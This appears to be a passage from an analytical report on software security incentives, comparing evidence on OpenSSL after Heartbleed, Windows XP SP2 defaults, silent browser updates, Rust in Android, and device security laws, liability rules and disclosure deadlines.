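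*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) compares OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed, the project had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations and almost 1,500 unanswered reports from users. Afterwards, a group of large technology companies paid for two full-time developers, and donations paid for two more. Walden used a statistical model to estimate that the project gained 122 code changes a month, on top of about 46. Within three months, the developers began requiring a second person to review each change. They didn't start the big clean-up of the code until February 2015, after they had built a team and agreed on rules.

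| | Before Heartbleed | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 4 | 30 | 7 |
| Average severity, out of 10 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

OpenSSL's vulnerability count rose more than sevenfold after Heartbleed, even though the software was probably becoming safer. Of the 91 vulnerabilities found in the three middle years, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. As with Firefox, this low share is weak evidence that the new code was better, but the other 86 were old flaws that were found through the extra searching and then fixed. Microsoft's product probably became safer too, but its counts fell after its reform. A likely reason for the difference is that Microsoft removed many flaws before release, while OpenSSL had to repair software already in wide use.

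Most of the changes were still in place at the end of 2019. The code had become simpler, and the number of automated tests had grown from 42 to 152. The developers had also cut the code by about a tenth, but it began growing again in 2016 as they added features, with no competitor forcing them to.

OpenSSL is an imperfect control for Microsoft or Zoom because its volunteers lacked a budget as well as rivals. Heartbleed also created some competition, since Google and the OpenBSD project each started their own version of the code. But the case does show that having too few people whose job is to look for flaws can lead to serious neglect even without a competitive race.

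### Who the disaster hurt

Mirai was at least as disruptive as Code Red, yet most device makers improved their firmware little afterward. The difference probably lies in who suffered. Mirai mostly hurt people who had never bought the hijacked devices, whereas the Windows worms shut down the offices of Microsoft's customers, and intruders on Zoom entered its customers' meetings. Heartbleed threatened companies rich enough to pay for the repair.

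## Before and after safer default settings

Owners of Windows XP computers could stop the Blaster worm for free by installing Microsoft's patch or switching on the built-in firewall, which blocks unsolicited connections. Many did neither. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* explains that security features were hard to find and that people often ignored them for fear that "something might break".

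A safer default protects even people who ignore advice, because they don't have to do anything. *The Attack of the Clones* cites a study of 300 million Windows Update users. Fewer than 5% had every available patch before Microsoft turned automatic updates on by default, and 90% did afterwards. The study could not include computers that never contacted Windows Update, so the true figure was probably below 90%.

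Defaults also matter to developers in a product race. Suppose a protection takes each developer two weeks to support. A developer that adds it voluntarily releases two weeks later than rivals that don't. If the platform owner requires it, they all lose two weeks and nobody falls behind.

### The firewall in Windows XP

Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP, in August 2004. It turned the firewall on in almost all configurations, according to CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004). It also turned on automatic updates, closed network ports (the numbered entrances other computers connect through) when no program was using them, and restricted the Windows service that Blaster had attacked.

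A firewall leaves flaws in place but stops outsiders from reaching them. eWeek's *Microsoft* reports figures that a Microsoft speaker gave in 2005. Since the service pack's release, critical vulnerabilities had fallen by half and all vulnerabilities by a third, but malware was 15 times less likely to infect a computer with the service pack. If these figures are right, most of the benefit came from keeping attackers away from flaws rather than from reducing the number of flaws.

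The figure of 15 comes from Microsoft's internal analysis and covers only some of the most dangerous malware, according to HITB's *Windows 15 times more resilient with XP SP2* (2005). Later data from Microsoft's removal tool, which deletes common malware from customers' computers, imply a much smaller gap.

| Period | Compared with Service Pack 2 | How many times higher the infection rate was |
|---|---|---|
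| Early 2005 | XP with no service pack or Service Pack 1 | 13 to 15 |
| First half of 2007 | XP with no service pack | About 4.7 |
| Late 2009 | XP with Service Pack 1 | About 1.5 |

The range in the first row is from Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP SP2 Distributions Pass 200 Million* (2005). The other two ratios are calculated from published figures. Rains reports in *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* that the tool cleaned 60% fewer computers running Windows Vista than running XP Service Pack 2, and removed 91.5% less malware from Vista than from XP with no service pack. If both are rates per computer, 100 infections under Service Pack 2 correspond to 40 under Vista and about 470 (40/0.085) under the original XP. For late 2009, Silicon Republic reports that Service Pack 3's infection rate was less than a third of Service Pack 1's and less than half of Service Pack 2's. If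 those fractions are close to exact, Service Pack 1's rate was only about one and a half times Service Pack 2's.

People who install a large update are probably more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate all three ratios. The gap shrank even though this bias should have grown over time, since anyone still using Service Pack 1 in 2009 had ignored five years of updates. This may be partly because the first figure covers selected malware, while the others cover everything the tool removes. Attackers had also come to rely more on tricking users, according to Rains, and a firewall can't stop a program the user has chosen to open.

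Symantec instead counted the computers scanning the internet on behalf of botnets. Route Fifty's *Finally, some headway in the battle for Internet security?* (2005) reports that the number fell from more than 30,000 a day in late July 2004 to fewer than 5,000 a day by the end of the year. According to CRN's *Symantec*, most of the drop came in mid-August, while Microsoft was rolling out the service pack, and mainly involved two ports that the new firewall rules blocked or restricted. However, blocking incoming connections prevents new infections without removing old ones, so the firewall alone probably didn't cause such a sudden fall. Symantec also credited other measures. The number rose again in the first half of 2005, to 10,352 a day (Symantec, 2005).

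Microsoft's *Here’s why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP* says that the company took many of its best programmers off other projects to work on the service pack and delayed the release a few times. The worms had given Microsoft a reason to accept these disruptions, and it risked few sales by being late because it dominated the desktop market.

### Updates that install themselves

A default delivered in an update protects only the people who install the update. By the time Microsoft had distributed 250 million copies of Service Pack 2, about three quarters of users in Japan, Germany and France had installed it, but the company was disappointed with overall uptake.

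Google's Chrome removed this step from the start by installing updates in the background. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) compared Chrome with three other browsers using Google's web server logs, since browsers send their version number with each page request. They counted each browser once a day and calculated the share running the newest version 21 days after its release. The table gives the best result for each browser.

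| Browser | What the user had to do | Share on the newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Restart the browser at some point | 97% |
| Firefox | Accept the update with one click and restart | 85% |
| Safari | Approve the update in Apple's system updater | 53% |
| Opera | Reinstall the browser, with about ten decisions on the way | 24% |

Duebendorfer worked for Google, and Chrome's users in early 2009 had recently chosen a new browser, so they may have been unusually keen on new versions. But Opera's users had also chosen a less common browser, and three quarters of them were still on an old version. Safari's later releases reached only 33% because Apple required a recent version of its operating system. All these figures leave out users of older major versions, such as Firefox 2, so total exposure was higher.

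After an earlier study, users had written to the researchers to explain why they put off updates. Some had seen an update prompt appear during a public presentation. Others disliked a new interface or had seen an update break something, and they weren't sure they could undo the update. These are sensible reasons, and security warnings don't address them.

*The Attack of the Clones* covers a wider range of software. It followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers between 2008 and 2012. For each batch of vulnerabilities, the researchers estimated the share of computers still vulnerable on each day after disclosure. Among the 78% of updates that reached half of the computers during the study, the median time to do so was 45 days. All the computers had Symantec's security software, so their owners were probably more careful than average.

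Several of the programs switched to silent updates during the study, which allows a comparison within each program.

| Median days to patch half the vulnerable computers | Manual updates | Silent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 26 | 20 |
| Adobe Reader | 97 | 62 |
| Adobe Flash | 158 | 107 |
| All ten programs | 41 | 27 |

Silent updates cut the time by about a quarter to a third. The versions with silent updates were also the later ones, so other changes over those years may explain some of the improvement. Even so, 27 days is close to the 24 days that software developers took and the 30 days that other professionals took, so the default shortened the time for ordinary users about as much as technical knowledge did for developers.

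The study's results for Chrome look much worse than the 97% in the Google logs. Half of the vulnerable copies had the patch after 15 days, but it took 246 days to reach 90%. The logs record only browsers that people are using, while Symantec's data include copies that people installed and forgot. Forgotten copies can still be dangerous. Some printer drivers installed an old version of Adobe Reader to display the manual. The researchers showed how an attacker could get an outdated copy to open a malicious file even if the computer also had a patched one.

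Software makers benefit from silent updates too. Duebendorfer and Frei point out that when all users have the newest version, the maker gets fewer reports of bugs it has already fixed and can stop testing old versions. Chrome was a newcomer in a competitive market, so a firm doesn't need to dominate its market to adopt this default. Google published its updater's code in April 2009 for anyone to use. Opera introduced automatic updates that August, Adobe Reader in 2011, and Flash and Firefox in 2012. Competition from Chrome may have influenced Opera and Firefox, but Adobe wasn't competing with Chrome because it didn't make a browser.

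*Sell First, Fix Later* predicts that firms that patch more effectively will release software earlier, so silent updates could also encourage firms to rush releases. But they get the fix to more people.

### Memory-safe code in Android

Android changed a default for the programmers who write the system. C and C++ compilers often accept code that can write past the end of a block of memory. Rust's compiler rejects code if it cannot check how that code uses memory, unless the programmer deliberately marks it as "unsafe".

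Google's figures come from Android's security bulletins, which list serious flaws that outsiders reported for a reward or that its own staff found.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September |
| 2025 | Under 20% | Not given |

The fall in memory errors' share of all flaws exaggerates the improvement. If the 223 memory errors in 2019 were 76% of the total, there were about 70 other flaws that year. The same calculation gives about 150 for 2022, so the share fell partly because the number of other flaws roughly doubled. Google's total for all flaws stayed at around 20 a month over those years. People who search for flaws to earn rewards may have switched to other kinds as memory errors became harder to find.

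But the remaining flaws were less dangerous. According to Google (2022), memory errors were 36% of that year's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. Removing memory errors therefore reduces harm proportionally more than it reduces the total number of vulnerabilities.

Google had also improved its testing tools and added protections to its older code. It argues that these can't explain the change, because other projects adopted them without a similar shift and memory errors still make up about 70% of vulnerabilities across the industry. The comparison is reasonable but rough, and Google itself warns that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation.

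Even if memory errors are a small share of vulnerabilities, there can still be many of them. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a month with about ten times as many patched vulnerabilities as the earlier monthly average. If a fifth of those were memory errors, that month alone had more of them than Google projected for all of 2024. This wouldn't show that Android's new code had become worse, because AI tools now search old code and the flaws could be there.

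Rust doesn't eliminate the problem either. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) notes that a Rust working group has collected more than 900 vulnerabilities in public Rust code. Nobody can compare that number with C++'s record without knowing how much code was involved. The paper also notes that programmers regularly misuse Rust's unsafe option. In Android, about 4% of the Rust code is marked unsafe.

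The most important result for product races is that Android's developers also work faster in Rust. Besides the shorter reviews and fewer withdrawn changes, Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size. The comparison covers only Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages, so skill probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Rust can also make the product more efficient. Google saved several megabytes of memory in Android's ultra-wideband radio software by running the Rust code inside an existing process, because C++ code would have needed a separate, restricted one.

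If these results hold elsewhere, safety and speed need not conflict once a team knows the language. But learning it takes time. Review times improved most between 2023 and 2024, several years after Android began moving to memory-safe languages, and Vander Stoep tentatively attributes the improvement to growing expertise. Google could wait that long, but a start-up that needs to release a product in six months might stay with the language its programmers already know, even if switching would make them faster later.

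Google said it made the move because memory errors had become more expensive and complicated to manage. Google pays for rewards, fixes and monthly bulletins, so it saves money when new code contains fewer of these errors.

### Compatibility and control

Microsoft, Google and the browser makers suffered some of the harm caused by flaws in their software, through angry customers, support work or repeated repairs, though most of it fell on others. The developer of a single Windows game suffered almost none of the harm from the Blaster worm and had little reason to ask customers to turn on a firewall that might block the game.

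A platform owner can impose such a burden on every developer at once, but only if the developers will stay. By Anderson's account, Microsoft couldn't count on that in the early years of Windows, but by 2004 its developers had few alternatives. A smaller platform that broke its developers' programs might have lost those developers, and even PHP and Rails changed their defaults only after years of resistance over compatibility or convenience. Customers bear some of the burden too, because businesses often test an update before installing it, and their computers can remain vulnerable in the meantime.

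The same control can serve the owner's other interests. Duebendorfer and Frei acknowledge that silent updates take control from the user and give it to the vendor, and in April 2009 Chrome's users couldn't turn them off. A company can use silent updates to deliver an unwanted feature as easily as a security fix. Microsoft had already used its control of Windows to promote Internet Explorer. A faulty silent update also reaches nearly all users before anyone can warn them.

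Google has less control over Android than Microsoft has over Windows, because phone makers and chip suppliers add their own code. One of Android's protections, a memory manager called Scudo, surrounds some blocks of memory with forbidden areas, so that a program writing past the end of a block crashes instead of overwriting nearby data. Scudo made the one memory flaw found in Android's Rust code impossible to exploit. Google uses it on its own phones and is still working with other makers to make it mandatory. It also plans to assign separate CVEs, with suitably high severity ratings, to flaws that Scudo would have stopped, which puts pressure on makers that leave it out. Google has also begun to replace code in phone modems, starting with its own Pixel 10, according to *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband*.

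No platform owner puts pressure on the makers of cheap routers, though newer versions of Linux gave some of their routers better protection by default.

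## What regulation, liability and forced disclosure changed

A government can impose the same security requirement on every maker of routers or cameras, as Microsoft did for Windows programs, so that no firm falls behind its competitors by meeting it. It can also make firms pay for the harm caused by flaws in their products. Governments and researchers can put pressure on firms by disclosing flaws. Most of the laws below are so recent that their requirements are much easier to establish than their effects.

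### What the device laws require

The UK government began with a voluntary code of practice for makers of connected devices, published in 2018, and in 2019 it consulted on making parts of it law, according to *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* (2021). A UK government report cited in *Ask the Experts* (2020) argued against self-regulation because makers had too little incentive to follow good practice.

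| Law | Applies from | What makers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's connected-device law | January 2020 | Build in "reasonable" security, for instance a different password on each device |
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | Use no shared default passwords, publish a contact for reports of flaws with expected response times, and publish how long security updates will last |
| EU rule on phones and tablets | 20 June 2025 | Keep operating-system updates free for at least five years after they stop selling a model |
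| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are using, and severe security incidents |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | 11 December 2027 | Sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years |

Some of these requirements are weaker than they look. California's law leaves "reasonable" mostly undefined, and only public prosecutors can enforce it. The UK law sets no minimum period for updates, so a maker can promise only six months of updates as long as it publishes the end date. The EU phone rule applies to makers "if they provide" updates, which a maker could read as permission to provide none. The rule also gives makers four months to pass on a security fix once the source code is public. Samsung's averages in Acar and colleagues' data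 were 25 to 62 days, so this limit affects only the slowest makers.

The Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Its reporting duties took effect on schedule in September 2026, according to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), and the rest of the Act applies from 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies' disclosure was mainly voluntary before September 2026.

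The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance sets out short reporting deadlines. If a router maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that criminals are using a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the public, though the maker must also tell affected users. The Act requires makers to fix flaws "without delay" but doesn't set a specific number of days for the patch itself.

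### Compliance so far

The best series of measurements covers only one requirement, that device makers give outsiders a way to report a flaw. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports yearly checks of popular device makers' websites since 2018.

| Year | Share of makers with a channel for reports |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
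| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The UK law, which came into force in 2024, may have raised the 2025 figure by about six percentage points or by almost nothing, depending on the forecast used for comparison. The figure jumped in 2024, but the rise looks steeper against earlier years because the researchers had added many makers to their list, which caused a dip in 2023. In 2022, before the law applied, they had extended the existing trend and predicted just under 40% for 2025, close to the actual 40.5%. Forecasts based on the larger list were below 35%.

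The evidence that the law had an effect is stronger for response timetables. The UK regime requires makers to say how soon they will respond to a vulnerability report, which few would otherwise think to do. In 2025, 27.7% of makers had both a reporting channel and a timetable. That share had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Among makers with a channel, the share that gave a timetable rose from under half in 2023 to 68% in 2025. Some new policies mention the UK law by name.

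The UK law also makes retailers responsible for what they stock. At the four UK retailers where the researchers checked 15 makers in both years, the share with a reporting channel rose from 73% in 2024 to 90% in 2025. The share at American retailers rose more, from 45% to 78%, although the US has no similar national law. Much of the American rise came from a cap of 15 makers per retailer, which the researchers introduced in 2025. At Best Buy, the number of makers with a channel was 13 in both years, but the share rose from 57% to 87% because the list shrank from 23 makers to 15.

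The UK law covers only consumer products, yet 44 of the 48 business-device makers that Panesar and colleagues follow (92%) had a reporting channel. Business customers are more likely to ask about security, which is consistent with Moxa's better firmware.

Shared default passwords, which Mirai exploited, now seem uncommon in new products. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) cites a survey of 270 consumer devices. Researchers could obtain manuals or other documents for 170 of them, and 4.7% of those, or about eight devices, came with a default password. The other 100 could be worse, since a maker that publishes no manual may be careless in other ways. The survey also leaves out millions of older devices still in people's homes, which none of these laws required anyone to replace.

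Enforcement of the UK's device-security law has been gentle. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* lists over 100 product assessments and checks on more than 200 makers' disclosure policies. Where OPSS found problems, it supported "corrective action". Its published notices from April 2025 and from October 2025 to March 2026 concern construction products and general product safety, such as toys that could choke a child, and none was issued under the device-security law. Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS delivery report 2025-2026* (2026) notes that, across all its work, OPSS resolved more than 14,000 cases, mostly through advice and support.

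### Why software makers rarely paid

Most software comes with a licence that the user accepts by clicking a button or opening the box. It typically supplies the program "as is" and limits any compensation to the price paid. American courts have generally enforced these terms. In one case, the construction company Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, and a bug that Timberline already knew about made the bid $1.95 million too low. In 2000 Washington State's supreme court held that the licence still limited Mortenson's compensation to the price of the software.

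People who never accepted a licence face other obstacles. US courts usually don't award compensation for financial losses caused by a defective product if nobody was hurt and nothing else was damaged. If hijacked cameras knocked a website offline, its owner would also have to show that the camera maker owed them a duty of care, and the maker would blame the criminals. These rules help explain why users bear most of the cost of flaws.

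### Three cases against device makers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices regardless of what a licence says. It used this power against a phone maker and two router makers.

| Company and year of settlement | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| HTC, 2013 | Its changes to phone software let malicious apps record sound or send text messages without permission, on millions of phones | Release patches and run a security programme, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years |
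| ASUS, 2016 | Flaws in its routers exposed files on disks plugged into them, and intruders reached more than 12,900 customers' storage devices | Tell customers about updates and run a security programme, assessed every two years for 20 years |
| D-Link, 2019 | Its camera software had a fixed login, with "guest" as both name and password, and its routers had other well-known flaws | Test products before release, monitor for flaws, provide automatic updates and accept outside reports, assessed every two years for 10 years |

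None of the three paid a fine, and neither did Zoom in its later settlement, though a company that breaks an FTC order can be fined. D-Link fought its case for more than two years. In 2017 a judge dismissed the claim that its practices were unfair, because the FTC had not identified anyone harmed by them, but let most of the deceptive advertising claims proceed. A company that promises nothing about security is therefore harder to pursue than one that advertises it, which gives companies a reason not to make such promises.

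The order against HTC got its customers patches, but there is little sign that it made HTC's phones more secure than its competitors'. In Thomas and colleagues' scores, HTC's phones did about as well as Samsung's and worse than LG's, though those data start in 2011, before the order. The firmware figures for ASUS and D-Link, which showed almost no use of a basic compiler protection, also combine versions from before and after their settlements. None of the studies covered here tracked each company's products over time alongside those of a rival without an order, which a proper comparison would require.

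### When liability helps

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models what would happen if the law overrode those licences. It compares three policies: making the vendor pay for users' losses, making it pay users' costs of installing patches, and having the government set a security standard. In the model, users decide whether to install a patch, and those who don't also endanger others, because an infected computer spreads the attack.

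This makes full compensation risky. Suppose installing a patch costs a user $20 in time and trouble, and skipping it brings an expected loss of $50. Without compensation, the user installs it. If the vendor has to pay 80% of the loss, the user's expected loss falls to $10, and skipping the patch becomes cheaper. The unpatched computer may then infect others. If the vendor pays only half, the user still stands to lose $25 and installs the patch.

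The problem doesn't arise with a zero-day attack, which happens before a patch exists, because users have nothing to install. August and Tunca therefore find that partial liability for losses can be the best policy when zero-day attacks are likely and patching is fairly costly. When zero-day attacks are unlikely, a security standard can do better than either form of liability.

Their results suggest that the best policy differs between products. A cheap camera that never gets a patch resembles the zero-day case, because there is no patch that compensation could discourage its owner from installing. A browser that updates itself leaves its users with little patching cost. AI tools that find flaws quickly could make zero-day attacks more common, which would strengthen the case for liability, but they could also help makers remove flaws before attackers use them. The model doesn't include competitors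 racing to release a product. Neither does *Patching the Cloud*, whose vendor released earlier even though it bore more of the cost of its flaws.

### New liability law in Europe, proposals in America

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it comes in a device, as a download or as an online service. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Makers can't use licence terms to exclude this liability, and they owe no less if a criminal exploited the flaw. A product can also count as defective because its maker failed to supply a security update.

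Two parts of the directive should make cases easier to win. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and it must presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a customer in court after 2027.

The directive would have done little about Mirai, though. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data, so it doesn't cover a company that a botnet knocks offline or the owner of a hijacked camera that still works. The directive also exempts free software that people develop or supply outside a business, so it would not have made OpenSSL's volunteers pay for Heartbleed. But a company that builds such software into its product takes on the liability, which gives it a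 reason to check code it didn't write.

In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed that Congress stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability, while protecting firms that followed recognised secure practices. Congress had passed no such law by the time Biden left office. In June 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a related plan to make the US government's software suppliers submit proof of their security practices. Britain is reviewing its own product liability law, and the law firm CMS reports that the Law Commission planned to consult on reforms in the second half of 2026.

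### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

Disclosure puts pressure on software makers without involving a court or regulator. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, then publishes the details after a set deadline, whether or not a fix exists. CERT, the US computer emergency response team, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero has used 90 days since 2014.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate how public disclosure of a flaw affects the release of a patch. They found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. If a software maker had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while the flaw was secret, the average wait would be 100 days. Disclosure would raise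 that chance to about 2.5% a day and shorten the average wait to about 40 days.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the data that Arora and colleagues had made public. The raw data showed the reverse pattern, with publicly disclosed flaws staying unpatched for longer. One explanation is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and makers fix those first.

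The reanalysis then adjusts for severity and other factors, but appears to misinterpret the direction of its result. It concludes that patches took about 35% longer when disclosure was private, or 63% longer in a revised model, which would support Arora and colleagues, though with a smaller effect. However, the model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive coefficient means a faster patch. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source makers are also positive, and Arora and colleagues found that both were associated with faster patches. On this reading, the published coefficients imply that a privately reported flaw of average severity was patched at 2.8 times the rate of a public one in 2001 and 1.4 times in 2002, but at only 0.7 times in 2003.

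The result changed direction within three years, so it is not a sound basis for policy, and the model explains little of the variation in patch times. The original study may have accounted better for how flaws become public, but the estimate of two and a half times depends heavily on how researchers adjust for differences between public and private reports.

Jo's browser study, better known for its result on competition, gives a seemingly more precise estimate. Flaws disclosed within the research programme's set period received patches about 49 days sooner than flaws disclosed later (95% range roughly 42 to 56 days). Jo concludes that disclosure on schedule shortens patch times.

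The figure can't support that conclusion, because the programmes usually published once the maker had released a patch. Flaws that were patched quickly were therefore disclosed on time. A gap would appear even if deadlines had no effect. For example, if patch times were spread evenly between 0 and 200 days and the deadline was 120 days, flaws disclosed on time would have taken an average of 60 days to patch and late ones 160, a gap of 100 days. The programmes also sometimes gave more time to makers that were running late.

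Project Zero's own figures avoid this problem by including every report. In 2022 it announced that the average time to fix the flaws it reported had fallen from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, and that makers now rarely missed its 90-day deadline. But that deadline was in force throughout, so it can't explain the fall by itself. Patch times in Jo's data were falling by about 1.5 days a quarter anyway, and the same trend here would account for 18 days of the 28-day fall. The concentration of fixes before day 90 does suggest that makers plan around the deadline.

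Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors patched faster when they faced legislative pressure. No general law then required vendors to fix a flaw by a particular date, so most of this pressure was probably indirect, for instance through laws on how their customers protected data. It is therefore plausible that the Cyber Resilience Act will speed up patches, but a law aimed at vendors could have a larger or smaller effect than laws aimed at their customers.

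Publishing an unfixed flaw informs attackers along with everyone else. The Act avoids much of this problem by requiring that reports go to authorities rather than the public. Critics reply that a central store of unfixed flaws is an attractive target. The risk is real but limited, because the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and a national team can delay sharing a report in exceptional cases.

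### Cost, box-ticking and slower innovation

Small makers have the best grounds for complaint because, as with patches, much of the cost of complying is the same however few units a maker sells. A law could therefore drive small firms out and leave the market to large ones. The UK's requirements are unlikely to do this, since a web page and a published date cost very little. The Cyber Resilience Act asks for much more, including a risk assessment and years of support, but it lets makers of most products assess themselves and exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) notes that organisations supporting open-source software must also report but can't be fined.

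Exempting small makers entirely would miss many of the worst cases. Of the 68 makers that Panesar and colleagues added to their list in 2025, only 16 had a reporting channel.

There is good evidence that some makers treated the requirement as a formality. Some put their new policy among the legal notices on their website, where few researchers would look for it. The address for reports in Tefal's product manuals no longer worked. Six makers with a policy still forbade researchers from publishing what they found. A policy is also of little use if the people responsible for it don't understand it. In 2018 a developer reported a flaw in an app to the City of York Council through its advertised programme, and the council reported the developer to the police.

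These examples are a reason to choose requirements carefully rather than to have none. A maker can meet a requirement to publish an email address and then ignore the messages, but it can't comply with a ban on shared passwords without changing the product. An inspector can also buy two units and check within minutes whether their passwords match.

The best evidence on how regulation affects innovation comes from privacy law. A study of Google's app store by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues found that the EU's data protection law led about a third of apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have been of little value, or have made money only by collecting data, but a fall that large is a serious warning about the Cyber Resilience Act, which also covers apps. The device data show no such effect from the UK's lighter law, with 68 makers joining the list in 2025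 and 35 leaving. This is weak evidence, because the list covers the whole world and the researchers chose which makers to add.

The law is also partly meant to slow releases, and no maker falls behind if all of them have to slow down. That holds only if the law can be enforced against every rival. Panesar and colleagues found an unbranded GPS tracker on Walmart's website, and a regulator can do little about a maker it can't identify.

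### Which improvements came before the laws

Several of the improvements that these laws demand had already begun.

| Law | What was happening before it applied |
|---|---|
| UK product security regime, 2024 | The share of makers with a reporting channel had risen from 10% in 2018 to 27% in 2022, and fixed passwords in router firmware had become less common between 2020 and 2022 |
| EU rule on phones, 2025 | Google and Samsung had each promised seven years of updates for some models |
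| EU Cyber Resilience Act, 2026–2027 | Large makers already ran reporting programmes, and many paid for reports of flaws |

A law may prompt improvements before it takes effect. Makers knew from the UK's consultation in 2019 that rules were probably coming, and redesigning a product takes time. The EU adopted its phone rule in June 2023, four months before Google's announcement. The fall in fixed router passwords came after California's law and a 2020 European standard against shared defaults, so either could have contributed.

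Google and Samsung promised longer support than the EU phone rule requires, so the rule is more likely to matter for cheap phones, where competition has done less to lengthen support. A fair test would compare how long cheap models from before and after June 2025 receive updates, but the data won't be available until the 2030s.

The Cyber Resilience Act will be easier to judge. Panesar and colleagues expect about 43% of device makers to have a reporting channel in 2026 if the earlier trend continues. A much higher figure would be good evidence that the Act made a difference, as long as the researchers don't change their list again.
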